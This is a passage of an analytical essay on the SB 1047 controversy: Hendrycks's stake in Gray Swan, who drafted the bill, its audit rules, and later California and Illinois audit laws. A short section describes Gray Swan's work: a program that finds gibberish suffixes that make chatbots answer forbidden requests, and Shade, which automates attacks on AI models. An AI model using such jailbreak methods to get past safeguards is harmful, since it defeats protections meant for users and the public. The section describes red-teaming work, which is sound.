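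Supporters who wanted the bill judged by its text, whatever Hendrycks owned, had to be consistent and judge Li's argument by its reasoning and not by her funding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did so in *Dear Fei-Fei*, which compared her claims with the bill's provisions and pointed out that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms. Wiener had already amended the kill-switch requirement to exempt copies outside the developer's control, which answers Li better than a list of her investors does.

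Lovely's evidence about Congress is more circumstantial. He reported that three signers of the letter, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had together received more than $4 million in political contributions from the industry. Lofgren's daughter was a lawyer at Google. Pelosi's husband held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Pelosi's spokesperson replied that she owned no stocks herself and had no part in the trades. These interests were real, and members of Congress, unlike the sponsors, have a public duty to be impartial. But such contribution totals usually include gifts from companies' employees, who are numerous in Silicon Valley districts. The totals show whom the members would not want to offend, but they don't show why the members opposed this bill.

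Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, was also chief marketing officer at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, which had invested in OpenAI. Gorrell's article faulted Hendrycks for a business interest without mentioning this connection, so it held him to a standard of openness that Pirate Wires did not meet. The connection does not show that Founders Fund influenced the article, and most of what Gorrell reported about Gray Swan was accurate once corrected.

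The supporters were not consistently open either. Lovely's article in The Nation described opponents' money in detail but never mentioned Hendrycks or Gray Swan, although Pirate Wires had published its story nearly a month earlier. Alexander, an ally, described Lovely as an effective altruist, but The Nation did not tell its readers this. Alexander was more candid about his own position, saying that his account came from anonymous sources on the bill's side and referring to "our side".

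Alexander also gave evidence that weakens the claim about the opponents' stakes. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law. He reasoned that if the bill threatened to devastate the industry, its defeat should have raised AI stocks by about a third of the expected damage. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by an average of about 0.5 percent, the same as the Nasdaq. Alexander argued from this that opponents had exaggerated the harm. But if the bill would have cost these companies so little, they also had little to gain financially from defeating it. One day's prices for four very large companies cannot settle either question, and they provide no evidence about the private startups in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio.

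### Why the largest AI companies opposed the bill

The theory that big AI companies were behind SB 1047 was the easiest for supporters to answer. In an August 5 interview, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), Wiener said that Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would be "an odd thing" to do if it allowed them to capture their regulator. OpenAI also came out against the bill later that month.

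The theory fails as an account of who wanted the bill, but a law can still favor companies that dislike it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that the big companies might already feel safe from startups and so see no reason to pay for further protection. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that "the Googles of the world" could set up compliance systems much more easily than startups. Supporters answered that a company able to spend $100 million on training one model could afford to test it. That answer is convincing for most startups, which would never have come near the threshold, but less convincing for a young company just above it or one that had to pay lawyers to show it was below.

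None of this answers Gorrell's charge. He accused Gray Swan, which might sell tests to Google and OpenAI, of planning to profit from the bill, and did not accuse the developers themselves. Whatever Gray Swan earned from such sales would have been a cost to the developers. One would expect them to oppose the bill whether or not he was right, since companies generally dislike new liability. Their opposition fits Ball's account equally well, because he thought a movement outside the industry had captured the legislature.

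### The timing of disclosure

The opponents' own interests do not clear Hendrycks, because legislators need to know about the interests on both sides early enough to allow for them. Andreessen's seat on Meta's board and Pelosi's family investments were already public when each spoke against the bill. Gray Swan was still operating in secret when the Senate passed the bill in May and when Hendrycks testified to an Assembly committee on July 2. Unless he told them privately, legislators could not have known they had reason to ask him harder questions about audits. Ball stressed that Hendrycks co-founded the company while the bill was being written and promised to divest only after Pirate Wires had covered it.

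The late disclosure still had some value. Gray Swan launched six weeks before the Assembly's final vote, and Wiener made major amendments in between. Anyone following the dispute could have known about the stake by the time both houses approved the final text, including the audits. But the sponsors had already been advising on the bill for months, and disclosure is most useful while a bill's author is still deciding whose advice to take.

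No leading supporter seems to have said publicly that holding the stake was a mistake. Gray Swan came closest when it said Hendrycks was divesting to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". Alexander instead blamed "trolls" for turning the stake into a conflict of interest. One of his readers objected that they might have been pointing out a real conflict.

Wiener replied to Ball more directly than he ever spoke about Gray Swan, which did not come up in the August 5 interview. "I'm not a doomer," he said, and he gave an attack on the power grid as an example of the harm he had in mind. He also said he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and sent it to people he expected to object. After the veto, he told KQED that he had personally met with Andreessen Horowitz, several of the Stanford professors and the large technology companies that opposed him. The outline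 gave critics five months to respond before the bill was introduced, which weakens Ball's account of a legislature that consulted only one side, but it does not show who persuaded Wiener to write a bill.

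## Who wrote the bill

Gorrell's charge of private gain rests partly on his claim that the Action Fund wrote SB 1047 "in all but name". If the claim is true, Hendrycks's own organization chose rules that might have helped his company. Calvin said openly that the group worked on the bill. The dispute is over how much of the text the group supplied, and whether Wiener directed the work or merely approved it.

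### From discussion evenings to an outline

Wiener took up the subject in early 2023. The New York Times, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, traced the bill to a series of "AI salons" he attended in San Francisco that year, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the technology's future. Calvin gave a similar account to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, saying that people at San Francisco get-togethers talked about AI risk a great deal and that the senator became interested. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that someone once asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She prepared her pitch in the car on the way to the senator's office and heard a few months later that he had taken it to heart.

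Michaël Trazzi, who made a film about the bill, wrote in *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* that Wiener was discussing AI safety as early as March 2023. In the August 2024 interview that Frazier and colleagues published, Wiener estimated that he had started a year and a half earlier, around February 2023. None of these accounts credits CAIS with prompting his interest.

On September 13, 2023, Wiener published an outline of the bill as Senate Bill 294. It was an intent bill, which states what the legislature means to do, and it came too late in the year to move through the usual process. Legislators sometimes use intent bills to collect comments. Time reported that Wiener had drafted it and that it was less than three pages long.

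*Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, says the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the state which dangers they were testing for and how they would respond to warning signs. These developers would be liable for foreseeable harm. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model, and the state would set up CalCompute.

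Several main parts of SB 1047 were therefore public in September 2023. Wiener's office named none of the three future sponsors in its announcement, though some of them may have been among the "broad array of experts" it said it had consulted. It named the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, as one group it had consulted, and quoted the center's founder, Paul Christiano. It also quoted Katja Grace of AI Impacts, another group concerned with AI risk, and Roy Bahat, who runs the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta. People who feared an AI catastrophe were thus advising Wiener before he had sponsors. That fits Ball's account of whom the senator listened to, but makes it less likely that the Action Fund handed him the project.

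The outline gave no figure for the computing power that would bring a model under the law. Wiener told Time that legislators had yet to decide whether companies or individual employees should be liable, and that he knew of no agency that could enforce the rules immediately. He planned to have a full text by January.

### From three pages to nineteen

The bill was 19 pages long when it was introduced on February 7, 2024. In less than five months, someone had turned a list of aims into definitions, testing duties, deadlines and penalties. If the Action Fund wrote the bill, it must have done most of the work in those months. Trazzi wrote that Wiener published the intent bill to gather co-sponsors, and Calvin said that Wiener then contacted the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode.

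Calvin described his group's part at least three times in 2024: in May on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode about the bill (*Emergency Pod*), in July to Pirate Wires, and on August 19 to 80,000 Hours.

| Calvin's account | How the Action Fund began | Who shaped the text |
|---|---|---|
| May, podcast | Partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept making inquiries | The sponsors gave technical advice; Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions |
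| July, correction | After Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor" | Not part of the correction |
| August, interview | Not discussed, but Calvin spoke of Wiener contacting the Action Fund itself | The sponsors put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions; Wiener was "very deeply in the details" |

In all three accounts Wiener initiated contact, but they differ on whether the Action Fund existed at the time. In July Calvin said it did not, though in August he named the Action Fund as the group Wiener contacted. He may have been using the name loosely for colleagues who then worked at CAIS. When Pirate Wires revised its article, it quoted Calvin as saying that the request to co-sponsor came before the group was created, but its corrected sequence puts the request afterward. Both could be true if Wiener approached CAIS and the new group separately.

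A charity could have written the senator's bill or only checked his definitions, whether it already had a lobbying arm or set one up because he asked for help. The order is therefore weak evidence of who wrote the bill.

On the podcast, Calvin seems to have said that the sponsors had also worked on amendments to the bill's language, although the automatic transcript is garbled at that point. Pirate Wires left out those words when it quoted him, even though they would have helped Gorrell's case. Calvin also said of the bill's technical definitions, "We have our clear intent," and that the wording should reflect it. He sounded like someone who had helped write the bill, and an adviser who had only answered questions would probably have put it differently. He said in the same conversation that he was speaking for himself and the Action Fund, and that Wiener too was open to amendments.

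Newspapers varied in how much credit they gave the group. In the New York Times report, Wiener said that he had created the bill with input from CAIS's lobbying arm. The Financial Times wrote in September that CAIS itself had "played a critical role in formulating the Bill" (The Irish Times reprinted the article as *Will California pass an AI law that is dividing Silicon Valley?*). The Financial Times gave no source for this stronger claim and did not say which parts CAIS had formulated. Alexander, whose sources were on the bill's side, wrote that it owed "much of its specifics" to the three sponsors, but said of CAIS's contribution only that he imagined it had provided technical expertise.

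### Where the provisions came from

The public versions of the bill, the committees' analyses and the participants' remarks make it possible to trace many of the provisions.

| Provision | First appeared | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing, with plans for warning signs | SB 294, September 2023 | Wiener's office, after consulting outside experts; the sponsors later added technical detail |
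| Identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | SB 294 | Wiener's office; drafter unknown |
| CalCompute | SB 294 | A Stanford proposal for a national research cloud |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | February 2024 | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 |
| Definition of artificial intelligence | March 2024, revised in April | International definitions, which the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener and others then adjusted |
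| Shutdown duty that clearly excludes altered copies outside the developer's control | June 2024 | Assembly privacy committee, responding to critics |
| Board of Frontier Models | June 2024 | Assembly privacy committee |
| Removal of the Frontier Model Division | August 2024 | Anthropic |

The bill's threshold was borrowed from Biden's order rather than devised by a sponsor. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill used the same figure as the order, which required developers of very large models to report to the federal government. Wiener said that his legislation drew heavily on the order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the bill addressed the same three categories of risk as the order. But Wiener's office had already mentioned chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks when it announced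 SB 294, so the order cannot have been the only source.

The definition of artificial intelligence also came from public sources. The February version closely followed a 2020 federal law. An amendment on March 20 replaced it with wording from international definitions, and in April the Senate Judiciary Committee added an element from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The committee said it had worked with several stakeholders, including Wiener, but did not say whether the sponsors were among them. The final text kept the new definition with small changes.

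The origin of CalCompute is less clear. Alexander wrote that Economic Security Project Action, the California sponsor's parent organization, came up with the idea, and that somebody then made a deal to combine its wishes with those of the AI safety groups. Economic Security California Action (2024) promoted the project in a February 2024 release, and Olle said that a public cloud would help people with brilliant ideas who lacked the computing power to pursue them. But SB 294 already included CalCompute, which Wiener's office said built on a Stanford proposal, and Calvin said that the sponsors were approached after SB 294. Either Alexander gave the group too much credit, or it was talking to Wiener earlier than Calvin's account suggests.

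There is less evidence that Encode shaped the text, and none of the provisions in the table can be traced to it. Calvin named it among the groups that Wiener approached for help with the details. In the part of its letter that the Assembly privacy committee printed, Encode praised the bill's "essential safeguards" and explained which models the bill would cover, but did not mention drafting. Encode may still have contributed, since advice given in a meeting seldom appears in a committee's analysis.

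The committee's June analysis is the most detailed public record of who changed what, and why. Its staff found that a developer might avoid most of the bill's requirements by copying its own model, because the draft treated a copy as a "derivative" and largely exempted derivatives. They also noticed that the draft required developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which arguably meant only that they had to try. The committee closed the first gap, turned the second provision into a clear prohibition, and made outside audits compulsory.

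The committee staff recorded the sponsors' view of one clause, which excluded any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. Read literally, the draft might have excused the maker of a robot that stabbed several people, because the maker could have used a knife instead. "According to the author and sponsors," the staff wrote, the exemption was meant for information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee narrowed it accordingly, changing language that the sponsors had defended or at least understood differently. The passage confirms that the sponsors were explaining the bill's wording to legislative staff alongside Wiener, which is more than an ordinary supporter does.

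The committee also added the Board of Frontier Models to the bill. Opponents later told the Financial Times that they feared CAIS had lobbied for influence over the board. Wiener dismissed the arguments against CAIS as "a conspiracy theory". CAIS may have wanted influence over the board once it was in the bill, but the committee said it created the board so that people from universities, industry and the open-source community would supervise the Frontier Model Division. The committee had just given the division the power to change the computing thresholds.

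The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had asked Wiener to drop it, and he told Frazier that he was "not wedded to that". Calvin thought it was fair for Anthropic to doubt that a state agency could find enough money and technical talent. He also mentioned California's budget deficit, which gave the Assembly Appropriations Committee its own reason to cut the cost. He said the amendments met "a good fraction" of Anthropic's requests, though some in a different form. The New York Times reported that the company had wanted the government to step in only after real harm. The final bill still required precautions before training began.

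So a company that had declined to support the bill got an agency removed from it. If the Action Fund had the control that Gorrell's phrase implies, it either agreed to the removal or argued against it and lost.

### How much of the first draft survived

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March 20 and August 22, five times in each house, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). They kept the basic structure of the February draft, and left its opening findings and technical definition of a computing cluster almost word for word. They also kept the 10^26 figure, the $500 million measure of damage, the written safety protocol, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the identity checks on customers.

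Legislators replaced the bill's main legal test. Under the February draft, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out a dangerous capability. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Wiener later renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and changed its terms. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer could not test a model that did not yet exist, and the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption in June. By the end of August, the bill instead required every developer of a covered model to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law, and no longer included the perjury penalty.

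Other parts of the February draft were also stricter:

- It covered any model with capabilities similar to those of a model above the threshold, however little computing its developer had used. The final text had no such clause, and added the $100 million minimum.
- It barred a developer from even starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The final text barred use and release, and required precautions before training.
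- It let the attorney general seek the largest penalties for violations that had hurt nobody. In the final text those penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

One deleted clause is relevant to the suspicion that the bill would have given power to its sponsors' movement. The February draft required developers of models without a safety determination to implement all "covered guidance", which included safety standards "generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". Groups such as CAIS could therefore have helped write standards that developers would have been legally required to follow. The clause was still in the bill when the Senate Judiciary Committee examined it in April, but the reference to nonprofit experts was gone by June. The final text instead required developers to take account of industry best practice when they reviewed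 their protocols each year. It is not known who proposed the clause or who removed it.

Whoever wrote the February draft therefore supplied the structure of the final bill and much of its vocabulary. Committees, critics and at least one AI company then changed the standard developers had to meet, the agency that would oversee them and when they could be punished. "In all but name" may fairly describe the Action Fund's part in some of the February provisions, but it poorly describes its part in the bill that reached Newsom.

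### Outside drafting in Sacramento

Wiener was following common practice when he asked outside groups to fill in his outline. In a 2010 investigation, the San Jose Mercury News found that outside interests had sponsored nearly 40 percent of the bills introduced in California's 2007–08 session and about 60 percent of the bills that became law. Sponsorship is still routine.

Critics of the practice say it lets private interests write the rules they want and leaves legislators to put their names on the result. A busy legislator with a small staff may leave most of the work to the sponsor. Sponsors reply that they supply knowledge the legislature lacks. Calvin in effect acknowledged the critics' worry when he told 80,000 Hours that some legislators defer heavily to their staff and outside partners, but he said Wiener had wanted to understand and agree with the approach himself.

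Having sponsors did not by itself make SB 1047 suspect, since most of the laws in the Mercury News count had them too. But the critics' objection applies to it as much as to a bill from a trade association. Few legislators could have judged for themselves whether 10^26 operations was a sensible threshold or whether a testing procedure was adequate, so the experts who advised Wiener had unusual influence over those decisions.

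### The missing drafts

The public documents show that Wiener published the bill's main ideas in September 2023, that the sponsors helped develop them, and that others rewrote important parts of the resulting bill. The evidence that Wiener approached the sponsors and made the final decisions is largely his word and Calvin's. Both had reason to say so, because a bill written by a lobbying group would have been easier to attack. Their account is still plausible, because Wiener discussed the provisions in detail in interviews and negotiated changes with committees and companies, which would have been difficult for a senator who had only put his name on the bill.

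The drafts from September 2023 to February 2024 would settle most of the remaining questions, especially if they show who made each change. Emails between Wiener's legislative director and the sponsors would show whether the Action Fund sent finished clauses or comments on his, and whether he ever overruled it. Wiener's 2023 calendar would show when he first met with CAIS and with Economic Security California Action. The calendar and the Action Fund's incorporation papers would together clear up the confusion in Calvin's accounts of how the group began.

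A records request might not produce the most useful of these documents, because California's Legislative Open Records Act lets the legislature withhold preliminary drafts and members' correspondence. The sponsors are free to publish their own copies.

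## Whether Gray Swan stood to gain from the bill

Hendrycks could profit from SB 1047 through Gray Swan only if the bill made the company more valuable while he owned part of it. Whether he stood to gain therefore depends on what Gray Swan sold, what the bill would have made developers buy, and when he gave up his shares.

### The company and its products

Hendrycks founded Gray Swan with Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou, computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023, those three and several colleagues had written a program that finds strings of apparent gibberish that, when added to a forbidden request, make a chatbot answer it. Kolter later joined OpenAI's board, in the same month that OpenAI came out against the bill. Ball said Gray Swan was founded while the bill was being written. Its incorporation papers would show whether it was founded before or after Wiener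 approached the sponsors.

Shade, one of Gray Swan's first two products, automates attacks on AI models. It sends a model many prompts designed to make it break its rules and records which succeed, a practice known as red teaming. Cygnet, the other, is a language model built to withstand such attacks. It uses a technique called circuit breaking, which Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues published in June 2024. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker who gets past the refusal often gets a full answer. Circuit breaking changes the model's internal activity so that its output becomes incoherent when it starts to produce harmful text.

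SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models for dangers and to take reasonable care to install safeguards. Shade could have helped with the testing, and developers might have wanted a technique like Cygnet's for the safeguards. Pirate Wires said both products were well placed to benefit from the bill, though Gorrell argued this in detail only for Shade.

Gray Swan's contract with the British government, worth about £129,000, is better evidence of a connection than either product. According to Pirate Wires, the contract covered "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement". SB 1047 included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its harms. So before the bill's final vote, Gray Swan already had a contract to measure an ability that the bill would have required developers to assess.

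### From launch to divestment

Gray Swan launched publicly on Tuesday, July 16, 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks testified for the bill. By Wednesday people on X were accusing him of a conflict of interest, and he replied that the company did not plan to offer the audits the bill required. Pirate Wires published Gorrell's article on Friday. On Thursday, July 25, Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks had decided to divest his "entire financial stake" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

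In the same statement the company said that it was not, and would not become, "an AI compliance auditing company", and that its business model was independent of the bill. This answers only part of Gorrell's charge. Without becoming an auditor, Gray Swan could still sell Shade to a developer that needed to test its own model. The claim about its business model was broader, but a company can benefit from a law even if its business model doesn't depend on it.

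Neither Hendrycks nor Gray Swan seems to have said publicly how much of the company he owned. Pirate Wires gave his title but no percentage. Goldman later wrote that critics had attacked Hendrycks for being an "investor" in Gray Swan, which might suggest that he had put in money, though founders often receive shares for their work instead.

The evidence that Hendrycks completed the divestment comes mostly from him. In November 2024, when he became an adviser to Scale AI, he told Fortune, "As with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity," according to Goldman. If he was still advising Gray Swan, as the company had said he would, this implies that he no longer owned any of it. Goldman's own account mentions only his promise to divest. In a footnote on Astral Codex Ten that autumn, Alexander wrote that Hendrycks "divested from his equity" in Gray Swan. Hendrycks probably did, but neither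 he nor the company appears to have published a document that confirms it.

Alexander also gave an inflated figure. He wrote in the main text of his post that Hendrycks "gave away ~$20 million in AI company equity" after critics used it against him, which readers naturally took to mean Gray Swan equity. After some objected, Alexander explained in the footnote that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was the xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down, so he did not give up $20 million because of SB 1047.

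How he divested also matters, because if he sold the shares while buyers still thought the bill might become law, the price could have included some of the gain he was trying to avoid. He could instead have given them away or returned them to the company. Alexander's words "gave away" suggest that he took no money, but they come from the sentence that Alexander had to correct.

### How the audit rule developed

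When Gorrell wrote his article, the bill had required outside audits for only a month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), reproduces much of the June 5 text together with the committee's changes. The June 5 text already required a developer to make sure that it followed its own safety protocol, including by "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate", but it did not require an outside auditor in every case.

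| Version of SB 1047 | Outside audits | The state's role |
|---|---|---|
| June 5, 2024 | "As appropriate" | A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would offer auditors optional accreditation |
| Committee amendments, June 18 | Compulsory from 2028; developers needed a certificate before using or releasing a model | The division would accredit auditors, and only accredited ones could issue certificates |
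| Final text, August | Compulsory every year from 2026; no certificate needed before release | The Government Operations Agency would regulate how auditors worked, without accrediting them |

In their analysis, the committee's staff did not explain why they made outside audits compulsory or say who had asked for the change. They did sometimes say whose concerns they were addressing, quoting the California Chamber of Commerce's complaints about other provisions and reporting the sponsors' view of one exemption. The audit idea may have been the staff's own, or the sponsors could have suggested it in a meeting, which the staff would not necessarily have mentioned.

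It is also unclear who moved the starting date up from 2028 to 2026. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists three later rounds of amendments, on July 3, August 19 and August 22. If the date changed in July, Hendrycks still owned his shares, but by the August amendments he had already announced that he would give them up.

Gorrell's withdrawn claim that the Frontier Model Division could designate outside auditors was nearly right about the June amendments, whether or not it still matched the bill in mid-July. Under those amendments, a developer would have needed a certificate from an auditor the division had accredited. Accreditation would have limited competition among auditors, making audits more profitable for the accredited firms. The final text let developers hire any outside auditor who followed best practice and the state's regulations.

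### What the auditors would have checked

Hendrycks's main defense on X was that the bill called for the kind of audit an accounting firm performs. Suppose a developer commits in its protocol to trying 10,000 attack prompts on a new model and delaying the release if more than ten succeed. An accountant could inspect the records to check that the developer ran all the prompts and respected the limit. It takes a specialist in attacking AI models to judge whether 10,000 prompts were enough, or whether a skilled attacker would have found something worse. Gray Swan employed such specialists, so it stood to gain much more from audits that judged the quality of the tests than from audits that only checked the records.

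The final text mostly supports Hendrycks, because the tasks it gave auditors are familiar to a large accounting firm. It required the developer's protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The auditor's report had to assess the steps the developer had taken to comply, identify any violations and recommend improvements. It also had to assess the developer's "internal controls", a financial auditing term for the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow the rules.

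But the auditor had to check compliance with all the developer's duties under that section of the bill, and some of them were matters of judgment. The developer had to use "reasonable care" in testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not release the model if such a risk remained. An auditor could hardly confirm compliance with these duties without some view of whether the tests were good enough. The attorney general could also seek penalties from auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules, up to $10 million for a set of related violations. A careful accounting firm might therefore have hired technical experts, and Gray Swan could have supplied them.

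Hendrycks's distinction was thus a fair description of most of the audit, though it overstated how clear the line was between checking procedures and judging tests.

### The demand for tests

Gorrell replied that somebody had to produce the evidence an accountant would inspect. This is true even if every audit were as narrow as Hendrycks said, because the developer would still have to test its model. The June 5 text supports this reply more strongly than Gorrell did, because it contained two provisions, both absent from the final bill, that would have helped companies like Gray Swan more directly than the audit rule.

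According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one clause required the developer to describe how its testing procedure would account for changes to the model "performed by third-party experts" who were trying to bring out dangerous abilities. The clause did not clearly require developers to hire such experts, since a company might have tried to imitate them with its own staff, but hiring some would have been the obvious way to comply.

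The other provision concerned the exemption for models that a developer judged to be harmless. A developer could not rely on the exemption if it had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable danger or a weakness in its testing. The bill counted a problem as foreseeable if certain outside bodies had already identified it, including any independent "capability-testing organization" that the Frontier Model Division or the National Institute of Standards and Technology had cited. If either agency had cited Gray Swan, the company's findings could have affected whether a developer was exempt. Of the known provisions, this one came closest to the power over industry standards that Gorrell feared. The committee removed the provision when it abolished the exemption.

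The final text required tests but did not require developers to buy them from anyone. It also did not require auditing tools, although Goldman summarized the critics as arguing that it did. The biggest developers had their own red teams, and some also worked with government institutes and nonprofit evaluators. A developer could have met its testing duties without paying Gray Swan.

A developer would still have had reasons to consider outside tests. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the "quality and rigor" of its investigation and compare its protocol with those of similar companies, according to the California Legislature. If one company used a respected outside test and its rivals did not, the rivals could look careless after an accident. Developers also had to tell the attorney general how to contact any third parties they had relied on to validate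 their compliance, so the bill's drafters evidently expected some developers to use outside help.

The duty most useful to Gray Swan was testing, which appeared in Wiener's outline in September 2023. The sponsors, including the Action Fund, then helped supply the technical detail. This history also weakens one possible defense of Hendrycks, that he had little to do with the part of the bill that could benefit him because it was the committee that made outside audits compulsory.

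### The size of the possible gain

A rough estimate of what the bill could have been worth to Hendrycks multiplies four numbers:

Hendrycks's share of the extra yearly revenue = covered developers × extra spending per developer on outside tests × Gray Swan's share of that spending × Hendrycks's share of Gray Swan

The second number includes only spending that the bill would have caused, because some developers would have bought tests anyway. Few of the inputs are known. In June 2024 there were no known covered models, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. A handful of companies looked likely to cross the threshold within a few years. The only public price for Gray Swan's work is the value of the British contract, about $165,000 at the time. The three scenarios below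 are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Term | Known or assumed | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | None known in June 2024; later number assumed | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Extra yearly spending per developer | Assumed; the low figure is the price of the British contract | $165,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Gray Swan's share of the spending | Assumed | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Hendrycks's share of Gray Swan | Real but undisclosed; figures assumed | 5% | 15% | 25% |
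| His share of the extra yearly revenue | Calculated | About $2,500 | $180,000 | $5 million |

These figures are revenue, so his share of the profit would have been smaller. But the value of his shares could have risen by more than a year's revenue, because investors in young companies pay for expected growth. If investors valued Gray Swan at ten times its yearly revenue, which is another assumption, the middle scenario would have added $1.8 million to the value of his stake.

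The high result is about 2,000 times the low one, so the estimate cannot show either that Hendrycks stood to become rich or that the sum was trivial. The extra spending is probably the most doubtful input, because if developers had done all the new testing themselves, both it and his gain would have been zero. The calculation does show that his gain could have been substantial without Gray Swan dominating the market, since the company wins only a fifth of the new business in the middle scenario.

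Once Hendrycks had divested his entire stake in Gray Swan, he had no share in its later revenue, however much developers spent. He could have profited from the bill's prospects only through any money a buyer had already paid him for the shares.

### Gray Swan after the veto

Gray Swan seems to have kept its promise not to become a compliance auditor, but it has given up little business so far by doing so. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the bill never created any demand for audits. No state required audits of this kind until Illinois passed a law in 2026, and developers do not have to hire auditors under that law until 2028.

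However, the company continued to sell tests, and at least one developer that SB 1047 was aimed at has used them. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, describes testing the model's defenses with Shade. Gorrell was right that the largest developers were potential customers for Gray Swan's tools. But Anthropic used them without SB 1047 in force, so Gray Swan did not need the bill to find such customers. Any gain from the bill would have added to a market that was already growing.

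### Auditor independence in the laws of 2026

The Illinois law, SB 315, revived much of SB 1047's audit rule. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance". The auditor must also assess a developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Both phrases also appear in SB 1047. The Illinois audit is narrower than SB 1047's because it covers only the part of the law on the developer's published safety framework.

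SB 1047 called for an independent audit but did not define independence in its audit section. Illinois added a requirement that the auditor's report name the people who worked on the audit, list any conflicts of interest they have and explain how the firm manages such conflicts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

After the veto, California legislators added provisions for outside audits to several AI bills and then removed them. One was SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047. At one stage it would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. AB 1405, a 2025 bill, instead set rules for auditors. A coalition of industry groups opposed it too, saying in a letter that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and that auditors had no adequate rules of professional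 conduct. The committee's staff concluded in 2026 that the lack of such rules was probably the main obstacle to requiring audits.

Newsom signed AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813, on September 9, 2026. The bills regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire them, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements". AB 1405 requires the state to create a public registry by 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct covered audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that these audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That is close to what Hendrycks said SB 1047's auditors would do.

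AB 1405 requires more than disclosure. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a "financial, business, employment, or other interest" that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It also may not seek or accept employment with the company during the audit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version with firmer limits, which banned any financial interest in the audited company apart from the audit fee and barred moving between the auditor and the company, in either direction, for 12 months. The final law covers more kinds of relationship but leaves more room to dispute which ones disqualify an auditor.

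The law also exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its independence and reporting rules, because the state's Board of Accountancy already regulates them. Legislators evidently expected accounting firms to do some of this work, much as Hendrycks had when he compared SB 1047's audits to those of PricewaterhouseCoopers.

SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which the state recognizes "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. These organizations must remain independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that in July, before the final amendments, the bill had one standard for checking whether a model met the law's minimum requirements and another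 for checking whether it was substantially safer than the law required. Only the verification organizations would do the second check. Hendrycks had made a similar distinction on X two years earlier.

These rules would constrain Gray Swan if it broke its promise and became an auditor. AB 1405 would probably prevent it from auditing a developer that was also buying Shade, because the sale would give it a business interest in keeping that customer happy. But Gray Swan could still sell the tests and leave the audit to an accounting firm, which is the arrangement Gorrell described. Someone who owned part of a testing company could also still help write the next audit bill, because the laws deal with an auditor's ties to the company it audits. They don't address the complaint about Hendrycks, which was that he had a stake in the effects of a law he was promoting.

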